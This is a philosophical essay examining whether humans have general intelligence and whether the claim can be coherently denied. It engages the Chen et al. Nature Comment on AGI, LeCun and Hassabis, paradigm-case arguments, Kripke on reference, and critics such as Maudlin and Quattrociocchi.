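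Burkart and colleagues also divide fast, effortless skills into *primary modules*, which natural selection built, and *secondary modules*, which an individual learns with effort and practises until they become automatic, as people do with algebra. Speed and ease therefore don't show that a skill evolved. Children can detect cheats by the age of three or four, and so can adults in every culture that researchers have tested, including the Shiwiar of the Ecuadorian Amazon. One would expect this from a primary module, but the skill could also be a secondary one, because children everywhere get plenty of practice with broken promises.

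### How specialised parts could improvise

Cosmides and Tooby accept that people can solve new problems. They distinguish *dedicated intelligence*, which is well designed for solving a fixed set of problems, from *improvisational intelligence*, which can also make use of temporary or local conditions, and say humans have both. Their example is a !Kung San hunter in southern Africa who tips his arrows with poison from the larvae of a local beetle species. Evolution can't have prepared him specifically for this, since most humans have never lived near the beetle or used poisoned arrows.

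They find this ability deeply puzzling. Selection can only build mechanisms that respond to situations as examples of some recurring type, so it is hard to see how selection could build one that exploits what is unique about a situation. They tentatively suggest that a combination can be new even when its elements are familiar. The hunter can think of the larva as an animal and as a source of poison, and of the arrow as a projectile. Having more ways to classify things gives him more combinations to try.

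Local knowledge is also dangerous because it can be false elsewhere. Mushrooms may be edible here, but eating the ones three miles away could be fatal. Cosmides and Tooby therefore think that people need a *scope syntax*, a system of mental labels recording where, when and for whom a piece of information holds. Knowing that Bo believes his arrows are at the camp helps you predict where he will go, but if you know that someone has moved the arrows, you won't look for them there yourself. These labels also let people imagine a baby reaching for a knife without believing that it has happened.

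Steven Pinker (*In the Light of Evolution*, 2010) thinks people reason about abstract subjects with faculties that evolved for physical and social life, which they extend through metaphor and by combining ideas. For instance, we talk about moving a meeting forward as if time were a path.

These proposals describe what a flexible mind would need more than how it would work, and Cosmides and Tooby suspect that nobody has a full account. They reject the idea of a single general-purpose engine, but they concede a great deal to the assumption that humans have general intelligence, because they treat human improvisation as real and unmatched in any other species. Symons's slogan doesn't rule out this flexibility either, because even if there is no general problem, people solve some of the many new problems they face.

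### What people get from one another

Another view is that the breadth of human abilities comes largely from culture, and that individuals are not especially good at improvising. Joseph Henrich, in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), describes the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people lived there comfortably and gave them cakes made from a fern called nardoo. The explorers began making their own, but without the steps for removing a substance that destroys vitamin B1. They ate large amounts, grew weaker and died. Their brains were as good as anyone's, but they lacked knowledge that the Yandruwandha had built up over generations.

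The tests on apes and children support the same conclusion. The two-year-olds did no better than the chimpanzees on problems about objects, but did better on social ones, including learning by watching others. Burkart and colleagues argue that social learning also helps explain how general abilities could evolve. A young animal that copies successful adults doesn't have to search through every possible action, which reduces the explosion of possibilities that Cosmides and Tooby worry about.

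Culture can't be the whole explanation, because a learner has to be able to absorb it. In the 1950s two psychologists raised a chimpanzee called Viki in their home and tried to teach her to talk, but she learned to say only about four words. A child in the same house would have learned thousands and could have gone on to learn algebra. That ability to learn is the child's own, even though other people invented algebra.

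If general intelligence means breadth and depth, it shouldn't matter whether they come from one mechanism or a thousand, as long as a person can use their abilities together on the same problem. A thousand mechanisms that could never share information would be more like a thousand narrow minds. The evidence on improvisation suggests that people do combine their abilities, though often imperfectly.

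Chen and colleagues' argument concerns *individual* humans, so abilities that depend on a group need more care. Reading and arithmetic are cultural inventions, but someone who has learned them can use them alone on a new problem, so they count towards that person's breadth. The 747 that Hassabis cited is different because nobody on the team could have designed it alone. Still, each member had to learn a part of the work that evolution had never prepared anyone for.

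## Is it coherent to say that no one has general intelligence?

The physicist Arthur Eddington said that planks aren't solid, and the philosopher Susan Stebbing replied that this was nonsense. Her reply may also work against the claim that people lack general intelligence, if people are our clearest examples of it. In that case, we could reject the claim without evidence about brains or test scores.

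### Stebbing and the plank

Eddington wrote in *The Nature of the Physical World* (1928) that stepping on a plank is like stepping on a swarm of flies. He thought the plank had "no solidity of substance", because it consists of tiny particles that move about in empty space and keep knocking your foot back up. He also claimed to be sitting at two tables, a familiar one that was solid and a scientific one that was mostly empty.

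In *Philosophy and the Physicists* (1937), Stebbing argued that "solid" just means having properties like those of a plank. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Susan Stebbing* (2017), she thought that a plank with no solidity was a contradiction, whatever physicists found out about planks. Janssen-Lauret (2023) describes her as also holding that philosophers must accept even results from physics that sound paradoxical, such as that a solid table is mostly empty space at the subatomic level. Physicists had discovered what solid things are like inside, which is no reason to think that solid things don't exist.

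Philosophers later named this kind of reply the *paradigm-case argument*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paradigm Case Arguments* explains it through Anthony Flew's defence of free will in the 1950s. Flew pointed out that men sometimes marry women they love without any threat or pressure. People use cases like this to explain what "of his own free will" means. So people sometimes act of their own free will, even if every action has a cause. A similar argument for general intelligence would run:

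1. There are people who can speak a language, do some mathematics, plan a journey and learn a new job.
2. Such people are paradigm cases of general intelligence.
3. So general intelligence exists.

Those who deny the conclusion don't dispute the first premise. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves write that humans can accomplish or quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things". The disagreement is about whether to call this general intelligence.

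Norman Malcolm, who published the first explicit version of the argument in 1942, thought such disagreements were easy to settle. Suppose two people see a fox clearly and agree about all its features, but one of them calls it a wolf. He has made a mistake about the word, and it's enough to tell him that people don't call such animals wolves. If he replies that "wolf" is correct even though everyone calls them foxes, he is being absurd. Usage is like the rule that a chess bishop moves diagonally, which no argument could show to be false. On this view, LeCun is like the man who calls the fox a wolf when he accepts that people can learn all sorts of things but insists that they aren't general.

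### Weak points in the argument

Some critics, including Watkins in *Farewell to the Paradigm-Case Argument* (1957), attacked the idea that a word can have a meaning only if there are real examples of it. Watkins pointed out that we can learn what miracles are from myths. People also understand "perpetual motion machine", although there has never been one. Someone who thinks nobody has general intelligence can therefore still understand the term from a description of what such a mind could do. This answers Malcolm's version of the argument, which relies on words that people can learn only from real examples. It doesn't answer Flew's, because he started from marriages that really happen.

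A stronger objection is that people may apply a word to real cases because they assume something false about those cases. In a superstitious society, people might explain "miracle" by pointing to their leader's recovery from a grave illness. The recovery was real, but it was a miracle only if a spirit caused it. Similarly, people may call human intelligence general because they assume that it could master anything, or that a single power underlies everything a person does. If so, LeCun and Gopnik are disputing those assumptions, and a list of human achievements does not answer their objection.

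But critics who say that ordinary speakers make such an assumption have to show that they do. One way is to ask whether speakers would withdraw the word if they learned that the assumption was false. People who discovered that an antibiotic had cured their leader would probably stop calling the cure a miracle. People who learned that humans can't pack shapes in four dimensions seem much less likely to stop calling human intelligence general, though this is a guess that a survey could prove wrong.

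The comparison with "solid" also fails because "general intelligence" is a technical term that people don't learn from human examples. Spearman used it for whatever his tests had in common, and AI researchers later used it for something else. People do learn the everyday word "intelligent" from human examples, so denying that humans are *intelligent* would be much like denying that planks are solid. LeCun and Gopnik don't deny that humans are intelligent. They object only to the word "general", and a specialist is free to use a technical term in an unusual sense.

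Anyone who uses "general intelligence" in a special sense should say so. *Paradigm-Case Argument*, an encyclopedia entry, notes that sceptical claims often seem plausible only because of an unnoticed shift between a word's usual sense and a special one. When LeCun says that there is no such thing as general intelligence, it sounds as if he means that people are good at only a few things, but his calculation about yes/no functions shows only that nobody can do everything. Hassabis makes a similar shift in the other direction. Most people would agree with him that brains are "extremely general" because they think of everything humans have learned to do, but he defends the claim by describing what a brain could learn with enough time, memory and data.

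Eddington himself replied to Stebbing in a talk at Cambridge in November 1938, which *The Philosopher Versus the Physicist* reconstructs from the minutes of the meeting. Stebbing had written that physicists were never concerned with chairs, only with certain properties of things, studied in isolation. Eddington answered that scientific books call a chair a chair, and asked, "why change usage?" He added that London's transport board consulted physicists when it wanted better seats for its buses. A Mr Watson in the audience asked whether the board had installed chairs or only the structures of chairs.

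Watson's joke exposed a real problem for Eddington, who by then thought that physics described only structure. But the point about the bus seats is a good one. Experts can correct what everyone else believes about a thing and still be talking about the same thing. A psychologist who finds hundreds of separate mechanisms behind human abilities is studying the same abilities that other people admire. The psychologist can't work out in advance what those mechanisms will be from the way people use "general intelligence".

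### If it means whatever breadth humans have

The claim that no one has general intelligence is self-contradictory if "general intelligence" means the breadth and depth of ability that humans actually have. Saul Kripke's metre stick example in *Naming and Necessity* helps explain why.

For many years the metre was the length of a particular metal bar in Paris. Ludwig Wittgenstein claimed that this bar was the one thing you could say neither was nor wasn't a metre long. Kripke disagreed. Someone might introduce the term by deciding that "one metre" will name the length a certain stick has at a certain moment. They would then know, without measuring, that the stick is a metre long at that moment. Yet the stick might have had a different length, for example if someone had heated it. The stick *fixes the reference* of "one metre", meaning that it settles which length the term names, but the term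 doesn't mean "the length of that stick, whatever it may be".

In the same way, someone could use "general intelligence" to name the breadth and depth that human abilities now have. Anyone who understood this definition would know, without any testing, that humans have general intelligence. Humans could still have lacked it, if our ancestors' brains had stayed as small as a chimpanzee's. But no one could accept the definition and consistently say that humans as they are don't have general intelligence.

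This definition rules out the denial, but it doesn't show that human abilities are broad. Similarly, the metre bar in Paris was a metre long by definition, but nobody could conclude from this that it was a *long* bar.

Defining a term by a sample also requires saying which feature of the sample matters. Kripke's stick has a weight and a colour as well as a length, and the definition works because it specifies length. People have many features that might matter to intelligence, including how many tasks they can do, how fast they learn new ones, and the fact that they learn by moving about in the world. "The intelligence that humans have" could refer to any of these, and a machine might match people in one but not another.

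### If it means competence at every possible task

On this definition, nobody has general intelligence, because no finite mind could do every possible task. The denial is then coherent and true, but we learn almost nothing about humans in particular from it, because it would be equally true of any machine anyone could build.

In the 1970s the philosopher Peter Unger argued in a similar way that hardly anything is flat, because every road and table has tiny bumps and so something else could always be flatter. Fred Dretske replied that a flat road only has to be free of the bumps that matter for roads, just as a warehouse can be empty even if it contains air and dust. We usually use "general" the same way. We call a store general even though it doesn't stock aircraft engines, and a hospital general even though it doesn't treat animals.

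Chollet wrote that human intelligence is "general" only in a limited sense, which Goldfeder and colleagues call a contradiction in terms. It would be one if "general" meant "unlimited", but the word doesn't mean that in phrases like "general store". Goldfeder and colleagues also set rules for a good definition of AGI. They reject definitions that cover everything computable, because no system with finite resources could meet them, and definitions that cover only some tasks, because these aren't truly general. Every definition must cover either all tasks or only some of them, so none could satisfy both rules. Their conclusion that AGI is a flawed concept therefore follows from the rules alone, regardless of what humans can do.

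### If it means one underlying capacity

Many people use "general intelligence" to mean a single capacity that explains why humans can do so many things. In that sense, "no one has general intelligence" is a coherent claim about human minds that could turn out to be true or false.

When Gopnik says that there is no such thing as general intelligence, she accepts that people have the abilities attributed to it, but thinks that no single capacity produces them. Her claim can be understood in the same way as the claim that there is no such mineral as jade. People in China had carved jade for thousands of years when the French chemist Alexis Damour showed in 1863 that the name covered two minerals, now called jadeite and nephrite, which are both tough and take a fine polish. After his discovery, it made sense to say that there is no such mineral as jade while accepting that jade objects exist.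 Neither test scores nor studies of mental modules have settled whether Gopnik is right.

Kripke's account also covers words like "gold". People can introduce such a word by pointing to some samples and deciding that it will name the substance that nearly all of them consist of. The word still names gold if a few of the samples are fool's gold. If the samples have no common nature, though, the decision fails to pick out a single substance, and what people then do with the word depends on what they wanted it for. Jewellers cared about how jade looked and wore, so they kept the word and applied it to both minerals, jadeite and nephrite.

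Scientists sometimes drop the word instead. In 1868 the biologist Thomas Huxley found slime in mud from the bottom of the Atlantic and took it for a very primitive living thing, which he named *Bathybius*. A few years later, a chemist on the research ship *Challenger* found that the slime was calcium sulphate, which formed when the alcohol used to preserve the samples mixed with seawater. Huxley admitted his mistake. Scientists concluded that *Bathybius* did not exist, even though the slime he had named was real, because he had meant to name an organism.

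People sometimes keep using a word after a surprise of this kind. Hilary Putnam imagined discovering that all cats had always been robots controlled from Mars. Most people would probably still call them cats and say that cats had turned out not to be animals. Mark Heller used an argument in Putnam's style to defend free action. Turner (2013), in *(Metasemantically) Securing Free Will*, groups Heller's argument with Flew's because both rely on how words get their meanings to argue that people could act freely even if determinism were true.

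Suppose researchers find that human abilities come from hundreds of mechanisms with nothing important in common. Someone who uses "general intelligence" to describe how much people can do could keep the term, as jewellers kept "jade". A psychologist who introduced the term to name a single cause would have to drop it, as Huxley dropped *Bathybius*. The two could agree on all the facts about the brain and still disagree about whether general intelligence exists.

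### Two claims in the Nature Comment

Chen and colleagues use humans as paradigm cases of general intelligence, which seems to conflict with their claim that one can coherently deny that humans have it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a paradigm case to the lump of platinum in Paris that used to define the kilogram. Denying that this lump weighed a kilogram would have been absurd. If humans have the same role for general intelligence, denying that they have it should be absurd too.

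Whether both claims can stand depends on what "general intelligence" means:

| Meaning of "general intelligence" | Are humans clear cases? | Is the denial coherent? |
|---|---|---|
| The breadth and depth that humans have | Yes, by definition | No |
| Competence at every possible task | No | Yes, and it is true |
| One capacity behind human abilities | Yes, unless research shows that there is no such capacity | Yes, and research could support it |
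| Strong performance across a stated range of domains | Yes, because they fit the description | Yes, but it is false unless the description demands more than humans can do |

Both claims can be true if the term names a single capacity. We would then start by looking for that capacity in humans, and we might not find it. But Chen and colleagues can't easily rely on this, because they don't define general intelligence as a single capacity.

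The last row is closest to the definition Chen and colleagues give, which covers five domains from mathematics to creative work. People are good examples of general intelligence under this definition because they do well in these domains. The claim that nobody does is coherent, since we can imagine a world of creatures that never learned to count or speak, but it is plainly false in our world. Someone who denies that humans have general intelligence would have to argue that these five domains are too few, or that human performance in them is too weak. Chen and colleagues could answer with evidence about what people can do, without *assuming* that humans have general intelligence.

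They may want to define the term by reference to humans for now, while leaving open the possibility of testing humans later. The kilogram changed in this way. Until 2019, no measurement could have shown that the metal cylinder in Paris had a mass of more or less than a kilogram, because the cylinder defined the unit. Then scientists redefined the kilogram using a constant of nature, and the cylinder's mass became something they could measure. If researchers ever agree on a measure of breadth that doesn't refer to humans, they will be able to test whether humans are general. Until then, it is unclear whether "humans have general intelligence" states a fact or explains what the term means.

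### The charge of circularity

Deniers can accuse their opponents of incoherence too. Goldfeder and colleagues call it circular to define generality by humans and then find humans general. They suspect that people do this out of an "urge for self-flattery" and because it's hard for us to imagine our own limitations.

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk, gives the simplest answer to this charge in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*. He asks whether general intelligence is real, and replies that it's "a term we use to refer to human intelligence, and humans exist, so yes." This isn't circular, because a definition can start with an example, just as the metre was once defined by a bar.

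This answer makes the assumption useless for most of the purposes people have for it. If we defined "general flight" as whatever chickens do in the air, it would follow that chickens have general flight, but nobody would learn how well chickens fly or whether some other bird could fly further. Likewise, we could move from "human-level" to "general" without further argument, but only because "general" would add nothing to "human-level".

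Ruthenis means much more than this by the term. He argues that people can model any mathematical object, so they could understand any system if they had enough paper. He thinks a mind either has general intelligence or lacks it, and that a distinct component of the mind is responsible for it. He also says that individual humans aren't generally intelligent when they aren't concentrating, which couldn't be true if the term simply referred to human intelligence, because people who are daydreaming are still human. So he is using the term for a particular mechanism. He may be right that this mechanism exists, but the fact that humans exist doesn't show that it does, and someone can deny it without contradicting themselves.

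### Is it only an argument about a word?

William James once found his friends on a camping trip arguing about whether a man had gone round a squirrel. The squirrel clung to a tree trunk and moved as the man circled the tree, so that the trunk was always between them. James said the answer depended on what they meant by "going round". If it means being to the north of the squirrel, then to the east, south and west, the man had gone round it. If it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it and to its left, he hadn't, because the squirrel had kept its belly towards him the whole time. Once his friends had separated these meanings, they had nothing left to argue about.

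The philosopher David Chalmers turned this into a test in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). Both sides stop using the disputed word and look for something they still disagree about that was part of the original dispute. If they can't find anything, they were only arguing about the word.

Chen and LeCun would probably agree on the facts about humans. Both could accept that people learn languages and mathematics, that chess programs beat every human player, and that nobody can master every possible task. They would still disagree about what LLMs can do, but that is a separate question.

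In his reply on X, LeCun also described his disagreement with Hassabis as largely one of vocabulary, and objected to using "general" to mean "human level". This seems mostly right, since both men accept that finite systems have to specialise to some degree. But LeCun goes further in his paper with Goldfeder and colleagues. They deny confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and say that humans have neither, even if "general" only means being able to *adapt* to any computable task, given time and resources. Hassabis thinks that brains can do that, so he and LeCun disagree about more than vocabulary, although nobody has ever had unlimited time and memory.

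Other disagreements also survive the test, because they don't depend on the words "general intelligence". Deutsch thinks people could understand anything that can be explained, while LeCun thinks there are tasks we can't even conceive of. Gopnik denies that one type of ability underlies everything people do, and many psychologists who study IQ disagree with her. The test may have to be repeated for other words, though. Two psychologists could agree that a few general processes work together with many specialised ones, and then argue about whether that counts as one ability. If they agreed about how all the processes worked and what would happen if one failed, they would disagree only about the word "one".

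Goldfeder and colleagues expect readers to object that their complaint about "general" is merely semantic. They answer that semantics is extremely important when a whole field is choosing its goal. They think the belief that humans are general has led people to define AGI as imitating humans, and that this aim is far too limited. Words can affect what researchers try to build, but someone who thinks humans are general doesn't have to think machines should imitate them. Hassabis thinks humans are general, and his company built AlphaFold to do something no human can do unaided.

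## Is it reasonable to set the denial aside?

Chen and colleagues set the denial aside because they find it "too disconnected from most AI discourse." They don't argue that it is false, and a view can be missing from most discussions and still be true.

### Rare or irrelevant?

The denial seems to be rare. Goldfeder and colleagues, who hold it, call the idea that humans are the paradigm of generality "ubiquitous in the literature." Even people who think AGI can never exist tend to share that idea. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible because mathematics can't adequately model the systems that engineers would need to model to build it. Yet it starts by asking whether machines can match "the general intelligence of human beings", which assumes that humans have general intelligence.

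But the denial is part of the discussion of AI. The Comment appeared on 2 February 2026, less than two months after LeCun's public dispute with Hassabis, in which Elon Musk took Hassabis's side. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025) reported that many people in AI and neuroscience disagreed with LeCun, so they knew of his view. The paper by Goldfeder and colleagues came out the same month as the Comment and cites it as a sign of how confused the term AGI has become. Chen and colleagues had been discussing their argument for a year and may have written the sentence before the dispute began, but LeCun had been denying that humans have general intelligence since at least 2019.

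If we could dismiss the denial because few people hold it, we could also dismiss the Comment's conclusion that current models have already reached AGI. *Position* (2026), a paper on memory in AI, calls that claim a minority view.

Researchers ignore some views that, if true, would make their conclusions false. A geologist who dates a rock to three billion years ago doesn't consider whether the world came into existence five minutes ago, with rocks that only look old. If it did, her date would be wrong, but that possibility has no bearing on any choice geologists face. The denial does affect choices in AI, since Goldfeder and colleagues use it to argue that the field should pursue a different goal.

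Someone who only wants to compare LLMs with people can set the denial aside, but someone who wants to know whether AGI has arrived can't, because if the denial is true, AGI hasn't arrived.

### What Turing wrote

Chen and colleagues also say that Turing would have shared their assumption. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) declined to settle whether machines can think by examining how people normally use the words "machine" and "think", since that would mean answering the question with an opinion poll. He replaced the question with the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Later in the paper, he called the original question too meaningless to deserve discussion.

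Turing never asked whether humans have general intelligence. Easwaran found only one use of "intelligence" after the title, where Turing says that the experimenter who designs a learning machine can use intelligence to improve it faster than natural selection would. "Intelligent" also occurs once, in a remark that intelligent behaviour presumably departs slightly from the completely disciplined behaviour of computation. So Turing took it for granted that people are intelligent, but he contrasted intelligence with the strict rule-following that makes a universal machine possible. In a 1948 report, he said that turning a brain into a universal machine would be the most extreme form of discipline, and that intelligence also requires initiative.

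This supports Easwaran's objection that universality belonged to Turing's account of computation. In his comment at Daily Nous, Easwaran adds that a universal machine usually works much more slowly than the machine it imitates, so it may also be much less intelligent if intelligence includes responding in good time. He thinks much talk of general intelligence illegitimately mixes Turing's universality with whatever sort of intelligence humans have. Hassabis's claim that brains are general "in the Turing Machine sense" seems to be an example.

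The imitation game gives Chen and colleagues better support. Turing liked the question-and-answer format because it let the interrogator bring up almost any field of human endeavour, and in his sample questions the interrogator asks for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. He would probably have agreed that people have a broad range of abilities. LeCun agrees too, but he disputes that the range is broad enough to call general. Turing doesn't discuss that in his paper, and even a clear statement from him would only tell us his opinion.

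### Arguing from a shared premise

A better reason for setting the denial aside is that people can argue from a premise their audience accepts. If both sides in a lawsuit agree that a contract is valid, the judge can decide whether one of them broke it without investigating its validity, though the ruling won't convince an outsider who thinks the contract is a forgery. Most of the Comment's critics believe that humans have general intelligence, so Chen and colleagues could fairly argue with them on that basis. They also had limited space. P. D. Magnus thinks they deal with some issues very quickly but doesn't hold this against them in a short Comment.

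They also concluded that LLMs have general intelligence insofar as individual humans do, a claim that doesn't depend on the assumption. They could have stopped there, but several of their other claims go further.

| Claim | If nobody has general intelligence |
|---|---|
| LLMs perform as well as individual people across several domains | Unaffected, since it depends on evidence about performance |
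| LLMs have general intelligence insofar as individual humans do | Can still be true, though neither has any |
| The machines Turing envisioned have arrived | Unaffected, since his game only compares machines with people |
| Some artificial systems are generally intelligent | False |
| Humans are "no longer alone in the space of general intelligence" | False, because humans were never in that space |

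Chen and colleagues also rely on the assumption in some of their replies to objections. They answer the criticism that LLMs confidently assert falsehoods by pointing out that people also have false memories and cognitive biases. Unless we already believe that people have general intelligence, this doesn't show that such errors are compatible with it. A denier could conclude that the errors disqualify both people and LLMs.

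Their reply about bodies is stronger. They point out that Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and that this didn't diminish his intelligence. Someone who denies that humans have general intelligence can agree, because losing the ability to move needn't make a person less intelligent, however general their intelligence was.

The comparison with Copernicus and Darwin, who each displaced humans from a special position, also remains partly valid. If a machine could do everything that people can do, people would no longer be unique in that respect, whatever we called that ability.

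### Good answers from an unintelligent system

Even if humans have general intelligence, it doesn't follow that LLMs do. Maudlin has no doubt that people are intelligent, but he objects that the same behaviour can be good evidence of intelligence in a person and poor evidence of it in a machine. He posted this objection at Daily Nous and again under Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026).

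Maudlin regards the step from behaviour to intelligence as an *inference to the best explanation*. When a student solves a hard problem, her intelligence is usually the best explanation, but not if we learn that she had a phone under the desk. He also gives the example of shopping for fruit. We can normally tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but a glance wouldn't be enough if we knew that many people had spent years making convincing imitations and that the shop might stock them. He thinks we should likewise consider that a large team of engineers built the LLM, and that it never grew up or went to school. On this view, it is reasonable to ask for more evidence from a machine than from a person, and Chen and colleagues are wrong to call it bias.

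His look-up table, which stores a reply to every possible message, is the extreme case. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* traces the debate over such systems back at least to the philosopher Ned Block. Nobody could build the table, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 strings of 100 words, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin considers the size irrelevant, because the table is only supposed to show that good answers don't guarantee intelligence.

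It does show that, and this is a problem for the Comment's definition. If general intelligence is just strong performance across many domains, the table has it. Chen and colleagues would have to accept this or add a requirement about how a system produces its answers. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces their claim to functionalism, the theory that mental states are defined by what they do. But a functionalist could agree with Maudlin about the table, since nothing inside it plays the role that memories and beliefs play in a person.

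The size does matter when we ask what explains an actual LLM's behaviour. No model has room to store a reply to every possible message, so it has to work out its answers to new messages in some other way. When another commenter asked whether any performance could be good enough to count as intelligent, Maudlin said that output alone never could be. He added that LLMs prove an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being larger than the visible universe. But LLMs prove this only if they are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

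Maudlin also says that we credit others with intelligence when we think they are doing something "appropriately similar" to what we do. He admits that nobody understands how we do it, which makes the similarity hard to check. In the same Daily Nous discussion, the philosopher Cameron Buckner mentioned one way to start. Researchers can alter the activity inside a model and see how its answers change, which sometimes shows that it is following something like an algorithm. Chen and colleagues are right that we don't look inside people's heads before calling them intelligent, but that is no reason to ignore what we find inside a machine.

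*Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* considers a similar objection about consciousness, that behaviour may be weaker evidence of it in AI systems than in animals, because animals share our biology and AI systems may be especially good at producing the right outputs for a test. According to the paper, this objection is strongest against anyone who tries to establish consciousness from behaviour alone. Intelligence is an easier case insofar as it is the ability to do things, because behaviour directly shows what a system can do.

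### Performance and intelligence

*Nature* published at least two letters in reply to the Comment. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus wrote the first, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, and Marcus posted a longer version online. New Savanna's *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026) reproduces a summary in which Capraro lists robustness, generalisation and reliability as what general intelligence originally required.

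Quattrociocchi and colleagues give several examples of misleading performance. Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that some people credited with passing a Turing test, exploited superficial conversational cues and the gullibility of its judges. In medical studies, models kept answering accurately after researchers removed essential information from the questions, but became unreliable when the questions changed slightly. Psychologists in the 1960s trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them, and the birds could then do the same with photographs they had never seen. Quattrociocchi and colleagues think this doesn't show that the birds could reason flexibly about anything else.

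In their most useful example, people and models judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions, and the final verdicts often matched. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people frequently lowered their confidence or declined to give a firm verdict, while the models tended to give confident verdicts even when the prompt said the evidence was uncertain. A benchmark that scored only the verdicts would not have shown this difference.

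These examples show that a high score can have several causes and that researchers should vary the test before drawing conclusions from it, but they don't show that people pass where LLMs fail. People are also sensitive to small changes in a task, as results with Wason's card puzzle show. If general intelligence requires robustness to such changes, a denier will say that people lack general intelligence. Quattrociocchi and colleagues therefore need a standard of robustness that people meet and LLMs don't, and experiments like the one on news sources to show that difference.

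They also cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and say that such figures are hard to reconcile with general intelligence. The estimate is weak evidence because it is a forecast and because a company can fail to benefit from very capable workers. Johnson reports that Chen and colleagues had already rejected profitability as a test of intelligence.

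The law professor Brian Leiter, who runs Leiter Reports, gave an example in which performance is harder to distinguish from intelligence. Legal researchers have found that LLMs decide cases more like law students than like judges. Leiter thinks this is because judges sometimes rely on political or economic considerations that they leave out of their written opinions, so a model trained on the opinions never learns about them. Another commenter replied that this sounded like ignorance rather than a lack of intelligence. The reply is convincing, since a brilliant student who had read only the same opinions would make the same mistake. A better test of intelligence is whether a model could find out what judges really do, as the student could by working for one.

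### Does a known mechanism explain intelligence away?

Vannacci objected in *Nature* on 9 April that next-word prediction, a known mechanism, already explains what LLMs do. A longer version in Italian, *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, grants that it is often hard to trace how a model arrived at a particular answer, but says that this complexity doesn't make the model a mystery in the way the human mind is. To establish AGI, someone would have to show that the known mechanism can't fully account for the system's behaviour.

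This sets a condition that people might not meet either. Suppose neuroscientists one day explain everything a person says and does in terms of cells and chemistry. Vannacci's condition would then count against human intelligence, though most of us would think the scientists had explained how it works. Also, knowing that a model predicts the next word tells us what engineers trained it to do, but not how it gets a new mathematics problem right. Leon Bergen, one of the Comment's four authors, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building such capable systems.

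Chen and colleagues don't seem to have published an answer to either letter, or to Maudlin. The Comment does anticipate some of the criticisms. For example, Quattrociocchi and colleagues object that LLMs lack lasting goals of their own, but Chen and colleagues had already compared LLMs to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Will Conner, a commenter at Daily Nous, found this argument hasty. He thinks it plausible that *general* intelligence includes forming new goals in unfamiliar situations, and an oracle that only answers questions might be intelligent without being able to do that.

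### Is it a bad question?

Magnus thinks the Comment's argument goes wrong in some details, but he objects more to its question. In *Turing cycles*, he describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so AI may have it in one sense and not in another. He is also suspicious of the term AGI. He thinks people needed it only because companies had started marketing all sorts of machine learning as "AI", including neural networks, which people in the field didn't call AI in the 1990s.

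One commenter at Leiter Reports went further and called "human intelligence" incoherent, comparing it to the word "game", which Wittgenstein thought nobody could define. The commenter imagined aliens whose favourite pastime is staring at a rock. Some people would call this a game because it is a form of play, others would disagree because it involves no choices, and arguing about the word wouldn't help. Another commenter replied that many people regard intelligence as a *cluster concept*, one that applies to things with enough of a set of typical features, and that this doesn't make it incoherent. That seems right, since chess is a game even if nobody can decide whether rock-staring is. But people could still be clear cases of intelligence and LLMs unclear ones.

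Magnus's objection would no longer matter if an LLM were at least as good as people at every ability in the tangle, because the answer would then be yes however anyone sorted the abilities. As long as it is better at some and worse at others, a plain yes or no leaves out most of what we want to know. Turing had a similar complaint about asking whether machines can think, and he replaced that question with one that an interrogator could answer by playing a game.

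## If humans are the standard, which humans, and on which tasks?

In Turing's sample game, the hidden player is asked to write a sonnet and replies that they never could write poetry. Asked to add two numbers, the player takes about 30 seconds and gets the sum wrong. Turing's standard was evidently an ordinary person, who lacks some skills and makes mistakes. Others who compare AI with "a human" have meant a university graduate, a leading professional or a whole panel of people, and a machine can meet one of these standards while failing another.

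### Curie, Einstein and everyone else

Chen and colleagues start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, and point out that "a human" is ambiguous. If it means the best expert at each task, no individual qualifies. Marie Curie won Nobel prizes in physics and chemistry but was no expert in number theory. If it means an imaginary person who is competent at everything, that also seems too demanding, since Albert Einstein didn't speak Mandarin. They conclude that a definition that excludes practically everyone must be about something else, such as ideal expertise or the collective intelligence of many people. In their view, general intelligence requires only as much breadth and depth as ordinary people have.

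This argument persuades only people who already accept that ordinary people have general intelligence. LeCun could agree that Curie never mastered number theory and take it as more evidence that people are specialised.

The example of Einstein also leaves out whether learning could fill the gap. Einstein didn't speak Mandarin, but he could have taken lessons. A system that keeps nothing from one conversation to the next can't fill its gaps that way. If general intelligence is partly the ability to learn, not speaking Mandarin hardly counts against Einstein, but the system's gaps are serious.

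Chen and colleagues say general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every task, superintelligence or a human-like architecture. The same reasoning supports the first three claims, because no human has any of those things. The claim about architecture needs separate support, since every human has a human-like one, so they argue that we wouldn't demand it of aliens.

In their three tiers of evidence, they compare a machine first with literate adults, then with specialists, and then with a handful of people in history. The tiers are levels of difficulty, and a system can do specialist work in some subjects while lacking abilities that nearly everyone has. Reaching the expert tier may therefore not be enough to show general intelligence, even though no one person has all of its olympiad medals and PhD-level skills.

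### A well-educated adult

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) try to check for gaps of that kind. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. To make this testable, they use the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which sorts the results of a century of intelligence testing into broad abilities and many narrower ones beneath them. They choose ten broad abilities and weight them equally.

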